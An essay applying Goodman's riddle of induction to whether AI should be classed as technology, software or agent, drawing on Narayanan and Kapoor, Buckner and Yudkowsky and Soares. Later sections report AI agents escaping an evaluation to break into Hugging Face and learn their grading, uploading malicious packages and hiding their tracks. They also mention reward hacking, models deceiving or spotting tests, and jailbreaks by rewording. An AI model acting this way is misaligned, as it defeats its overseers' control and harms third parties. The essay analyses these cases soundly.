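Goodman could deal with London by narrowing the hypothesis. "All ravens outside the Arctic are black" does not conflict with any hypothesis about Arctic animals, and its antecedent can inherit entrenchment from parents such as "regional population of a bird". Ravens in the Arctic are a harder case. A naturalist would say that birds of one species are usually alike in colour, whereas animals of one region usually are not. These overhypotheses favour the prediction that Arctic ravens are black. But Goodman used overhypotheses to compare how projectible hypotheses are, not to decide which hypothesis overrides which,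 so using them to break a tie would amend his theory. Taking account of the thousands of observed ravens would require another amendment, because the rule for overriding gives them no more weight than three kinds of white mammal. Both amendments seem reasonable, and here they give the right answer, since ravens do spend the winter in the Arctic and stay black.

The example also gives some support to the complaint about conflict. If no ravens lived in the Arctic, the two hypotheses would not conflict, and "All ravens are black" would be projectible. The verdict therefore depends on birds the naturalist has never seen. Goodman could reply that she may make a reasonable conjecture about them, as he allowed when the question is whether two predicates share an extension. That reply is fair, but it means nobody can apply the rules mechanically.

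### Whether anyone can know what is entrenched

Dorst's own objection starts from Goodman's point that entrenchment belongs to classes, not words. To know that the class of green things is well entrenched, one must know that earlier speakers used "green" for that class. But everything they called green before *t* was also grue. A parent who teaches a child "green" by pointing at a Christmas tree and a lawn is pointing at things in both classes. Explaining the word requires other words, which the child could misunderstand in the same way.

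According to Dorst, Goodman cannot give the natural response, that children's brains are alike and so pick out the same classes, because he rejected it when others proposed it. An inborn tendency to pick out green things would have to respond to some feature of the class, and Goodman had argued that no such feature separates "green" from "grue".

Relying only on one's own past use does not help either. Dorst draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein and published in 1982. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for the sum of 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both meanings, and it is hard to name a fact that rules out the second. Dorst argues that the same question arises about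 one's own past uses of "green". If he is right, Goodman's account relies on facts about entrenchment that are no easier to know than facts about which classes matter in nature.

Goodman remarks that every explanation must treat something as already clear, so he could reply that he takes it as clear that people share a language. Dorst answers that the same argument casts doubt on both our knowledge of nature and our knowledge of each other's words, so it is arbitrary to question only our knowledge of nature.

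A better reply is that the argument implies children could not learn what "green" means. They do learn it, so one of the premises must be false. Dorst himself suggests a likely candidate, Goodman's claim that no feature separates the two classes. Goodman showed that any description of such a feature can be reinterpreted to fit "grue" as well, but it doesn't follow that the classes do not differ. Dorst's objection is therefore strong against Goodman's claim that only the history of use can separate good predicates from bad ones. It is much weaker against someone who grants that we usually know what earlier speakers were talking about and wants to use their record as a guide.

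### Goodman's argument against all his rivals

Goodman could object to almost any rival account that it relied on entrenchment itself. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a painter can represent "green" with a single pigment but needs two for "grue", one for things before *t* and one for things after. Goodman replied that a painter could also represent "grue" with a single pattern of black and white cross-hatching. If Barker and Achinstein insisted on the usual ways of representing colours, they were relying on what people are used to, and therefore on entrenchment.

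Dorst shows that one can turn the argument on Goodman too. Call a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the date is before *t*, or if it is unprojectible and the date is after *t*. Every hypothesis that Goodman's rule has selected so far was both projectible and protoprojectible at the time, so this record doesn't show that the rule will pick out projectible hypotheses after *t*. Goodman could say that "projectible" is the better entrenched word, but then he would be using the rule to support itself. So he can't dismiss a rival merely because someone could reinterpret its terms. It is fairer to compare how well each account sorts real cases, including hard ones such as "agent".

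### Kinds, mechanisms and natural properties

W. V. Quine thought that biology could explain why we project some predicates and not others, which Goodman had treated as a matter of chance. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Green things strike us as similar and grue things do not, because natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led them to true expectations. Goodman objected that a creature guided by "grue" would have done equally well up to now, so selection could not have favoured "green" over it. That is correct if *t* is still in the future, but selection would have worked against creatures guided by versions of "grue" whose *t* has already passed.

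Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, treats Quine's argument as a practical reason to trust our inborn sense of similarity, though further evidence could overturn it. Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow that sense, "slough off the muddy old notion of kind" and use whatever predicates appear in their best-confirmed theories.

Quine's account gives two tests for a predicate such as "agent". The first is whether agents strike people as alike. They do, but people also see agents where there are none. In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all the viewers described characters who chased and fought one another. This sense of similarity is therefore a poor reason for projecting anything from animals onto machines. The second test is whether the best theory of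 the things in question needs the word "agent" to make its predictions, which only research on those things can determine.

Richard Boyd, who followed Quine in taking natural kinds seriously, gave a more detailed account of a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins share a song, a diet and a red breast because they interbreed and have common ancestors. A particular robin may lack one of these properties, but someone who has found several of them can reasonably expect the rest. The account also explains why finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, while finding that one man in a room is a third son is not evidence that the other men there are. The structure of copper makes all of it conduct electricity, but nothing about a room makes the men in it third sons.

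To apply Boyd's account to "agent", one would list the properties that go together in familiar agents and look for what makes them occur together. Animals pursue goals for long periods, protect themselves and seek resources. Natural selection is a large part of the reason, since an animal that looked for food but did nothing to avoid being eaten would leave few descendants. AI systems get their abilities from training. If training, or the pursuit of goals as such, also tends to produce self-protection, the record of animals is relevant to AI systems. If not, calling an AI system that pursues goals an "agent" may be correct and still give no reason to predict that it will protect itself.

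Of the rival accounts, Boyd's gives a forecaster the most definite thing to investigate. But two mechanisms are never exactly alike, and his account includes no general standard for how similar they must be for a prediction to carry over from one to the other.

In a 1983 paper, David Lewis proposed that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are more or less natural depending on how directly they can be defined in terms of these. Things that share a natural property resemble each other whatever language people speak. On this view "green" is more natural than "grue" because its definition in basic physical terms is shorter. That would break Goodman's symmetry between the two predicates, but no one can observe how natural a property is. We learn which properties physics needs by doing physics, which already involves projecting some predicates and not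 others. "Green" is also not especially natural, since leaves, paints and traffic lights look green for different physical reasons.

Lewis's test for "agent" would be the length of its definition in terms of properties such as mass and charge. Nobody could write out that definition, or the one for "technology". His account rules out a predicate such as "agent if examined before 2040 and tool otherwise", but it helps very little in choosing between "agent" and "technology".

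### Jackson's condition

In his 1975 paper "Grue", Frank Jackson denied that any predicates are unprojectible. He argued that the fault lies in how people use them. For example, "lobster" and "red" are perfectly good words, but someone who has seen only boiled lobsters shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red, because boiling made the ones he saw red.

Jackson turned this into a general condition. Suppose that all the *F*s in the evidence are *G*, and that they are also all *H*. One may then project *G* onto *F*s that are not *H*, unless one knows that the *F*s in the evidence would not have been *G* if they had not been *H*. If $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ stands for "if it had been the case that ..., it would have been the case that ...", the knowledge that blocks the projection is, for the examined things *a*:

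$$\neg H(a) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg G(a)$$

For the lobsters, *G* is "red" and *H* is "boiled"; for the emeralds, *H* is "examined before *t*". Examining an emerald does not change its colour, so the emeralds in the sample would still have been green if nobody had examined them before *t*. They would not have been grue, because a green emerald is grue only if it is examined before *t*. The condition therefore blocks the projection of "grue" but not of "green". To apply the condition to "agent", one would ask whether the systems people have watched acting as agents would still have done so in other circumstances, for instance if nobody had been testing them.

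Jackson's condition depends on knowing what would have happened. Dorst points out that philosophers usually judge such claims by considering the possible situation most similar to the actual one, and that someone brought up with "grue" might judge similarity differently. They would then say that the emeralds would still have been grue, and therefore blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue*, an article on this dispute, notes that everyone accepts Goodman's definition of "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", but that the supposed symmetry between claims about what would have happened is much less secure. Even if our claims are the better ones, we learned from experience that looking does not change colours, and all of that experience predates *t*. Jackson's condition therefore assumes that some earlier inductions are sound. A working forecaster can usually grant that, but the condition does not solve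 Goodman's riddle without those inductions.

A different weakness of Jackson's approach matters more for classifying AI. The approach works well for properties that depend on how people took the sample, but it is poor at detecting a badly chosen class, and the choice between "technology" and "agent" is largely a choice of class. Goodman's emeroses, which are emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later, show the problem. The emeralds in the sample would have been green whether or not anyone had examined them, so Jackson's condition does not rule out "All emeroses are green", which predicts green roses. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to deal with this. Peter Godfrey-Smith then considered the class that contains all emeralds and all unexamined roses. An emerald belongs to that class whether or not anyone examines it, so even the revised condition allows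 the prediction of green roses.

### Two proposals from 2025

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, looks for the difference between "green" and "grue" in measurement. A single direct measurement gives a central value and one unbroken range of error. A thermometer can show 20 degrees give or take one, but no single reading shows "either about 20 or about 30". If someone first examines an emerald so close to *t* that the clock cannot show whether it is before or after, the colour reading is still one range around green. Described in terms of grue and bleen, the same reading splits into two ranges, because the stone is grue if the time was just before *t* and bleen if it was just after. Scorzato concludes that people measure grue indirectly, by combining a colour with a time.

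He compares whole theories rather than simply banning predicates that nobody can measure directly, since physics uses many such predicates. He prefers the theory whose assumptions are shorter when each theory is in its shortest form, provided that the rewording keeps every measurement as precise as before. A theory of grue emeralds loses because it needs extra assumptions.

This is an ingenious way to stop people from making a bad theory look simple by inventing a word for it. But nobody can search through every possible rewording of a theory, so in practice people compare the shortest versions found so far. Scorzato also lets each theory choose which quantities count as directly measurable, within his rule about ranges. That choice leaves little room for dispute about colours, but no instrument measures agency, so two researchers could define "agent" using quite different measurements and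 disagree about whose theory is simpler.

Another proposal from the same year examines the links a hypothesis implies instead of placing conditions on its predicates. "All emeralds are grue" implies that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald that someone examined before *t*. Looking at the stone supports the first part, and looking at a calendar supports the second. These two pieces of evidence are unrelated, so the link is arbitrary. "All emeralds are green" implies that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is one that someone examined before *t*. This link is not arbitrary, because nobody can establish that a stone is grue without evidence of the date.

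The method works on many variants of "grue", but it gives odd results elsewhere. It counts "All swans are white and two-legged" as arbitrary on the evidence of a white swan with two legs, so one has to support the two halves separately. It also assumes that looking at a stone gives evidence of the same colour whatever the date, which someone who took "grue" as basic would not accept.

### Useful patterns that nobody has a word for

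All these accounts concern predicates that somebody can define. But image-recognition networks provide evidence about projectibility because they can make successful predictions from patterns that people cannot see or describe.

Researchers came across the patterns through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, a change invisible to people made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Most researchers assumed that the networks had picked up accidental noise in their training pictures. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered ordinary labelled photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the wrong class the network had given it. A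 picture that any person would call a dog might now have the label "frog". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and with a selection from ImageNet, which has larger pictures in nine classes. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time on the first and 11 per cent on the second.

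| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on the ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, each with a wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class moved to the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. Every altered dog in it was labelled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would have called ordinary dogs frogs and got almost everything wrong. The new network must have learned a good deal from the faint alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs. Buckner reports a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the edited pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

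Later work has qualified this without overturning it. Several research groups published comments in *Distill* the same year, and according to Buckner, even the initial sceptics ended up replicating and extending the findings. Gabriel Goh found in his comment that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels, but not to any important extent into the version with shifted labels. In another comment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors.

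Buckner questions whether a pattern must be either signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. When Buckner cycled through a particular forest in Germany, the flickering sunlight regularly gave him a visual migraine. The zigzag pattern he saw was an excellent sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. He calls such patterns artifacts and suggests that some of the networks' patterns may be artifacts too. His tests include whether very different methods find the same pattern and whether changing the pattern changes anything else about the object.

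Ang Li and colleagues have since carried out something close to the first test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They reported that the patterns were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as learning to fill in missing parts of a picture. Many of the patterns therefore look more like products of one training method than properties of frogs. The original experiments also tested the networks on photographs from the same collections as the training pictures. In Goodman's terms, those photographs are more like further emeralds examined before *t* than emeralds examined after it.

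The hidden patterns supported correct predictions about thousands of new pictures, although no one had ever projected or named them. This does not refute Goodman, because he called entrenchment a sufficient condition for projectibility, not a necessary one. His rules let people project a new predicate as long as no better entrenched rival contradicts it. On ordinary photographs the hidden patterns and the visible shapes mostly agree, so there is no conflict. They disagree about a doctored picture of a dog, and there the rules favour the hypothesis about shapes because its predicates are better entrenched. That hypothesis is correct, since the photograph does show a dog.

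Goodman's rules work less well where the unnamed patterns are the better guide. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold rely on similar patterns, which are spread over the whole molecule and beyond human understanding. These networks have predicted folds more accurately than older models built from concepts scientists understood. When the two kinds of model first gave different predictions for a protein, the older models' predicates were far better entrenched. A scientist who decided by entrenchment would have kept trusting the older models until laboratories had measured enough structures to show that they were wrong.

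## The case for projecting "technology" and "software"

Forecasts that treat AI as a technology can draw on a long record, because people were generalizing about tools and machines centuries before computers existed. The fullest such forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They have since restated and amended it in a newsletter of the same name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal is consistent with their expectation that it will have profound effects. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, for which earlier inventions offer no guidance.

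### From dynamos to chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor don't use Goodman's terms, but in his sense they project three generalizations from past technologies onto AI: new technologies take decades to change an economy, institutions adapt to the dangers, and people stay in control of what they have built. Each generalization rests on different past cases, and some of these cases are much better evidence than others.

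They explain why change is slow by dividing the process that takes an invention into the economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and over a longer period working habits, organizations and laws change around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the later ones. Their main precedent is electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos had hardly any visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines, which meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

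There is a similar delay within AI. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours of practice to play better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through much the same loop of practice and correction, but took over two decades because mistakes on a public road are dangerous.

To support the claim about institutions, Narayanan and Kapoor cite industries whose companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. That competition ended once regulation made the companies bear the costs of poor safety. They concede that social media was different. Companies there competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, nobody could easily trace the harm to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. Since Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport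 and others to resemble social media, their cases support only the claim that institutions often adapt.

Most precedents for human control come from factories and power stations. As machines took over manual work, people moved to operating, programming and inspecting the machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. Engineers automate the parts of a task that need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, while people keep control of the whole. Companies also test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

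### How fast businesses are taking up AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. AI as Normal Technology objects that two months is long enough for curious people to try a program but too short for anyone to reorganize their work around it. According to the newsletter, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But many of these people used only a small part of what ChatGPT offered. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

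The best figures on businesses' use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 firms every two weeks out of a sample of 1.2 million. Figures from before and after November 2025 need to be compared carefully, because the bureau changed its question that month. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the past two weeks, and it now asks about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the answers for seven sizes of firm. Under the old question, 3 to 5 per cent of firms in each size group reported using AI in late 2023, and 7 to 13 per cent did by September 2025. Under the new one, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it by October 2026.

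Much of the apparent tripling in use at large firms over thirteen months comes from joining two lines based on differently worded questions. A furniture maker whose accountant drafts letters with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* (2025) put the share at 11 per cent, from the bureau's November 2025 results under the old wording. For the same month, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which relays the bureau's data, gives 17.3 per cent under the new wording. The true gap between the wordings is probably wider, because Mint's figure gives more weight to firms with more employees, which use AI more.

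| What is counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI to produce goods or services (range across firm sizes) | 3–5% (late 2023) | 7–13% (September 2025) |
| US firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US working-age adults who use generative AI at work every day | 12.1% (August 2024) | 12.6% (August 2025) |

The first two rows come from the Census Bureau and the third from a tracker that Mint cites. Use grew by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points a year on the narrow question and by about 8 on the broad one, though over different periods. If the broad measure kept rising at that rate, half of US firms would be using AI somewhere in the business by the end of 2029. That is much faster than we would expect from the history of electric power. Daily use at work hardly changed in the one year for which there are figures.

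How much people use AI matters as well as how many do. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

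Both sides in the dispute over speed can cite correct figures because they are projecting different predicates. "Has adopted AI" applies to any firm where someone uses a chatbot. "Produces its goods with AI" applies to far fewer firms, and "is more productive because of AI" to fewer still. Evidence that the first is spreading quickly gives little support to a forecast about the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns the third, and the evidence so far favours their claim.

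Three years of small effects could also precede a sudden change. Diffusion might stay slow while people have to do the adapting and become fast once AI systems can do it for them. All the figures above fit that hypothesis as well as they fit "diffusion is slow". Unlike "grue", it also includes a mechanism that researchers could investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the worst obstacles, such as regulation, experiments on people and the need to coordinate whole industries, lie outside AI systems, so better systems would not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. This reply is strong for hospitals and airports but weaker for work such as programming, where a new firm can start with AI and has no old organization to rebuild.

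### Whether people stay in control

Critics have attacked the claim about control more than the claim about speed. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay false. Scott Alexander's objection is more substantial. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people, and he thinks much depends on whether AI systems can improve themselves in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters less, because a system that improved its own design would still face the same external obstacles.

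They also disagree about how far AI could exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, since much of the remaining error is chance. Alexander answered that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasters. In their rejoinder, Narayanan and Kapoor said that he had missed the point, because they mean people using all their tools, including AI. This definition is so broad that human ability improves whenever AI does, and it does not show that the people in such a team would still make the decisions. In chess, as they themselves say, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever move the computer recommends.

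In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) listed this attack with others by agents from Anthropic and Meta and called for aggressive regulation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), a response in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, admits that the original essay paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are developing and testing a system. It also admits that the essay was too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI might improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

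The newsletter also claims some support from these events for its earlier view that dangers would appear gradually, in time for people to respond. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and the agents were bad at covering their tracks. The public found out and reacted strongly while such agents were still far from causing serious harm.

In Goodman's terms, "People always stay in control of the technologies they build" is now a violated hypothesis, if it was not one already. "People regain control before the harm is serious" has survived, but only a few cases of this kind support it. The older cases add less support than we might expect from their number, because no dynamo or assembly line could search for a way around its controls. Jackson's condition would block the projection from dynamos to AI only if we knew that dynamos with that ability would have escaped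 control. We don't know this, so the condition allows the projection, but only because the past cases contain no evidence on the point, which is a poor reason for confidence.

### Writing, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also call AI a technology, but in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* they compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies (the passage is reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*). They argue that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss these models as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and regards language models as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds.

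These things all let people use what others know. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into a number, and a language model condenses a vast amount of writing into something that answers questions. A later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It treats AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution, whose earlier shocks led to the modern social sciences.

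These precedents support one of Narayanan and Kapoor's generalizations and weaken another. Institutions did adapt to print, though slowly. England passed its first copyright act in 1710, some 260 years after Gutenberg set up his press. But nobody controls a market or a language the way an operator controls a dynamo. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, but they still do not decide what the market does. Someone who projects from markets should therefore expect people to limit AI systems in some ways, often too late, but never fully control them.

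The comparison also fits some AI systems better than others. A language model that answers a question about history is much like a library. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are less like one, because they could take actions on a computer as well as produce text. Bureaucracies also act, sometimes in pursuit of aims that no one person chose, so Farrell and colleagues have a precedent for such systems, though many people would also call a bureaucracy an agent.

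### What "technology" has covered

Goodman credits past projections to a class of things, so the age of the word "technology" does not settle how well entrenched the predicate is. In the nineteenth century, English speakers mostly used the word for the study of the practical arts, as in the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded in 1861. It came to mean chiefly the machines and methods themselves only in the twentieth century. Earlier claims about "machines" and "inventions" add to the entrenchment of "technology" only as far as those words covered the same things, and they did not cover parliaments or languages. The class that Farrell and colleagues have in mind may be a good one, but only part of the older class's record can count toward its entrenchment.

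The arrival of new members does not by itself change a predicate's extension. An emerald that someone first digs up next year is already an emerald, and "things people make to get work done" can likewise include AI without changing its extension. That predicate has a long and fairly stable record. But it is too broad to support much inference, because it covers vaccines, zips and nuclear weapons, which spread at very different speeds and need very different controls.

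Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on a narrower predicate, "general-purpose technology". The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced it in the 1990s for technologies that spread through most of an economy and prompt further inventions wherever they are used. The predicate inherits entrenchment from parent predicates such as "class of inventions with similar economic effects", much as "radioactive" did from predicates for earlier classes of substances. But it has only a few well-studied examples, such as steam power, electricity and computers, and economists usually recognize one only after it has spread.

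With a record this small, a great deal depends on how one counts. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, suggests that superhuman AI fits most obviously into the class of past inventions. He estimates the chance that a threatening invention will cause human extinction, given that none has so far. He starts from the same Beta distribution as the marble model with *a* = 0.5. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate is:

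$$P(\text{extinction from the next one}) = \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

His results range from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent, a tenfold difference based on the same history. The lower figure corresponds to about 81 inventions and the higher to about seven, apparently because he counts inventions one by one for the first and by category for the second. He says that judging which inventions would have seemed threatening is subjective.

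The word "normal" causes a different problem. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for this. The newsletter replies that the word was meant only as a contrast with theories that make AI an exception, and that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. But a predicate that fits whatever happens cannot support a forecast. The thesis does rule out a sudden takeoff, and its proponents acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor.

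### What carries over from ordinary programs

"Software" raises more specific expectations. Someone used to ordinary programs expects to trace a fault to particular lines of code and expects the repair to last. They also expect the program to do what its specification says, every copy to be identical, and somebody to be able to switch it off.

Boyd advised asking what makes such properties occur together, and here they have two different sources. Copies are identical because a program is a digital file, and people can switch it off because it does nothing unless a computer runs it. The other three expectations depend on somebody having written each instruction for a reason. A trained model is also a digital file, but its most important part is a list of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. An automatic procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until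 the model does well on its training examples. We should therefore expect trained models to have the properties that come from being a file but not those that come from written instructions, and on the whole that is what happens.

Copies of a model are identical, since a company can duplicate the weights exactly, but they may still respond differently to the same words. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same request a thousand times, with the usual random choice of words turned off, and got 80 different answers. The differences came from tiny rounding effects that depended on how many other requests the computer was handling. After the researchers corrected for these, all thousand answers were the same. Identical copies also share their faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers an AI agent that controls almost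 every consumer device and whose misbehaviour destroys data on all of them, though it treats the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case.

Switching off also works, but only for those who control the computers and know that something is wrong, and it doesn't undo the effects of earlier actions. For example, according to The Nation, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public repository of program code, although OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Whether a system might resist being switched off depends more on its being an agent than on its being software.

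The expectation that behaviour follows a specification fails in an instructive way. A specification *S* says which outputs are acceptable for each input, and for some ordinary programs *P* engineers can prove that:

$$\text{for every input } x,\; P(x) \text{ is acceptable according to } S$$

Training offers nothing of the kind. It looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error on a finite list of examples as small as possible:

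$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Any two models that agree on the *n* examples get the same score, however much they differ on everything else. This is Goodman's riddle in another form. The examples fit the behaviour the developers want, but they also fit countless others, as the thousand emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". The behaviour a model learns depends on its design and on details of the training, and developers discover it mainly by testing.

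The Knight essay mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. It did exactly what its score rewarded, but the score did not specify racing. Even a model that has learned the right task may perform it unevenly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

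Faults in AI systems are harder to find than faults in ordinary programs, but they can be found. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave the tool part of the answer in the tests. People found this fault, but it lay in the choice of data, and reading the code line by line would not have made it obvious. A large language model has no short list of inputs to check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for examining models to get much better at catching such errors, but wrote in 2025 that "we are not there yet".

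Expectations about repairs carry over worst from ordinary software to AI. When programmers correct a faulty password check, the correction applies to every password typed afterward, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests only makes it more likely to refuse requests similar to those in its training. People regularly get past these refusals by rewording their requests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such refusals "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix them, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, the same request for a persuasive email can come from an advertiser or from someone starting a fraud. Repairs to ordinary software sometimes fail too, so the difference, though large, is partly one of degree.

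Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that protection should lie mostly outside the model. Engineers can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and build in rules that stop it when it crosses a set limit. The past record of these methods applies here because they were developed for ordinary software and act on the ordinary programs and permissions around the model. That record does not guarantee that the limits will be strict enough for a model that is good at finding gaps in them, and the newsletter's 2026 essay acknowledges that this kind of control is not a solved problem.

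### Systems that people grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a much darker conclusion from the same facts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than build them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not how the resulting weights produce a conversation or a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to biologists, who can read an organism's DNA but can't tell from it how the organism will think or act. Developers can therefore select systems that behave well in training, but they can't look inside to check why. If a system behaved well for a reason they hadn't intended, they would find out only when circumstances changed, and they would have no line of code to correct.

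The premise is largely right, and it explains why the three expectations about written instructions fail. But ignorance of how such systems work does not by itself show that nobody can control them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. Doctors used it fairly safely in the meantime because they knew its effects and limited the dose. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of argument for outside controls. Developers are somewhat better placed than those doctors, since they can inspect and alter every weight in a model, although they understand little of what they see.

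The weak point in this reply is that aspirin works the same way whether or not it is in a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they treat it as an engineering problem that testing can deal with. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, a problem with no parallel in the history of medicines. Researchers have to study AI systems themselves to measure how often this happens.

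Growing something also does not stop it from being a technology. People have grown wheat and yeast for thousands of years, and their generalizations about both have served them well. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore mainly an argument against projecting "software", a word whose use has changed. The statistician John Tukey first used it in print in its modern sense in 1958, for the programs and routines that people wrote to make computers useful. For decades, nearly everything programmers learned about software came from code that people had written. A programmer of the 1970s would probably have called a file of several billion numbers data rather than software.

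If "software" now covers such files, its extension has widened, and we can't assume that everything people projected about the older class also applies to the newer one. Projecting "we can find the faulty line" from spreadsheets to language models is then rather like projecting "green" from emeralds to roses because both are emeroses. Even if the word covered trained models all along, the evidence still comes almost entirely from written code. "Digital file" is a plainer predicate with a more stable extension, and it supports the two expectations that hold. "Program that somebody wrote" supports all five, but it is true only of the code that runs the weights, which determines only a small part of how the system behaves.

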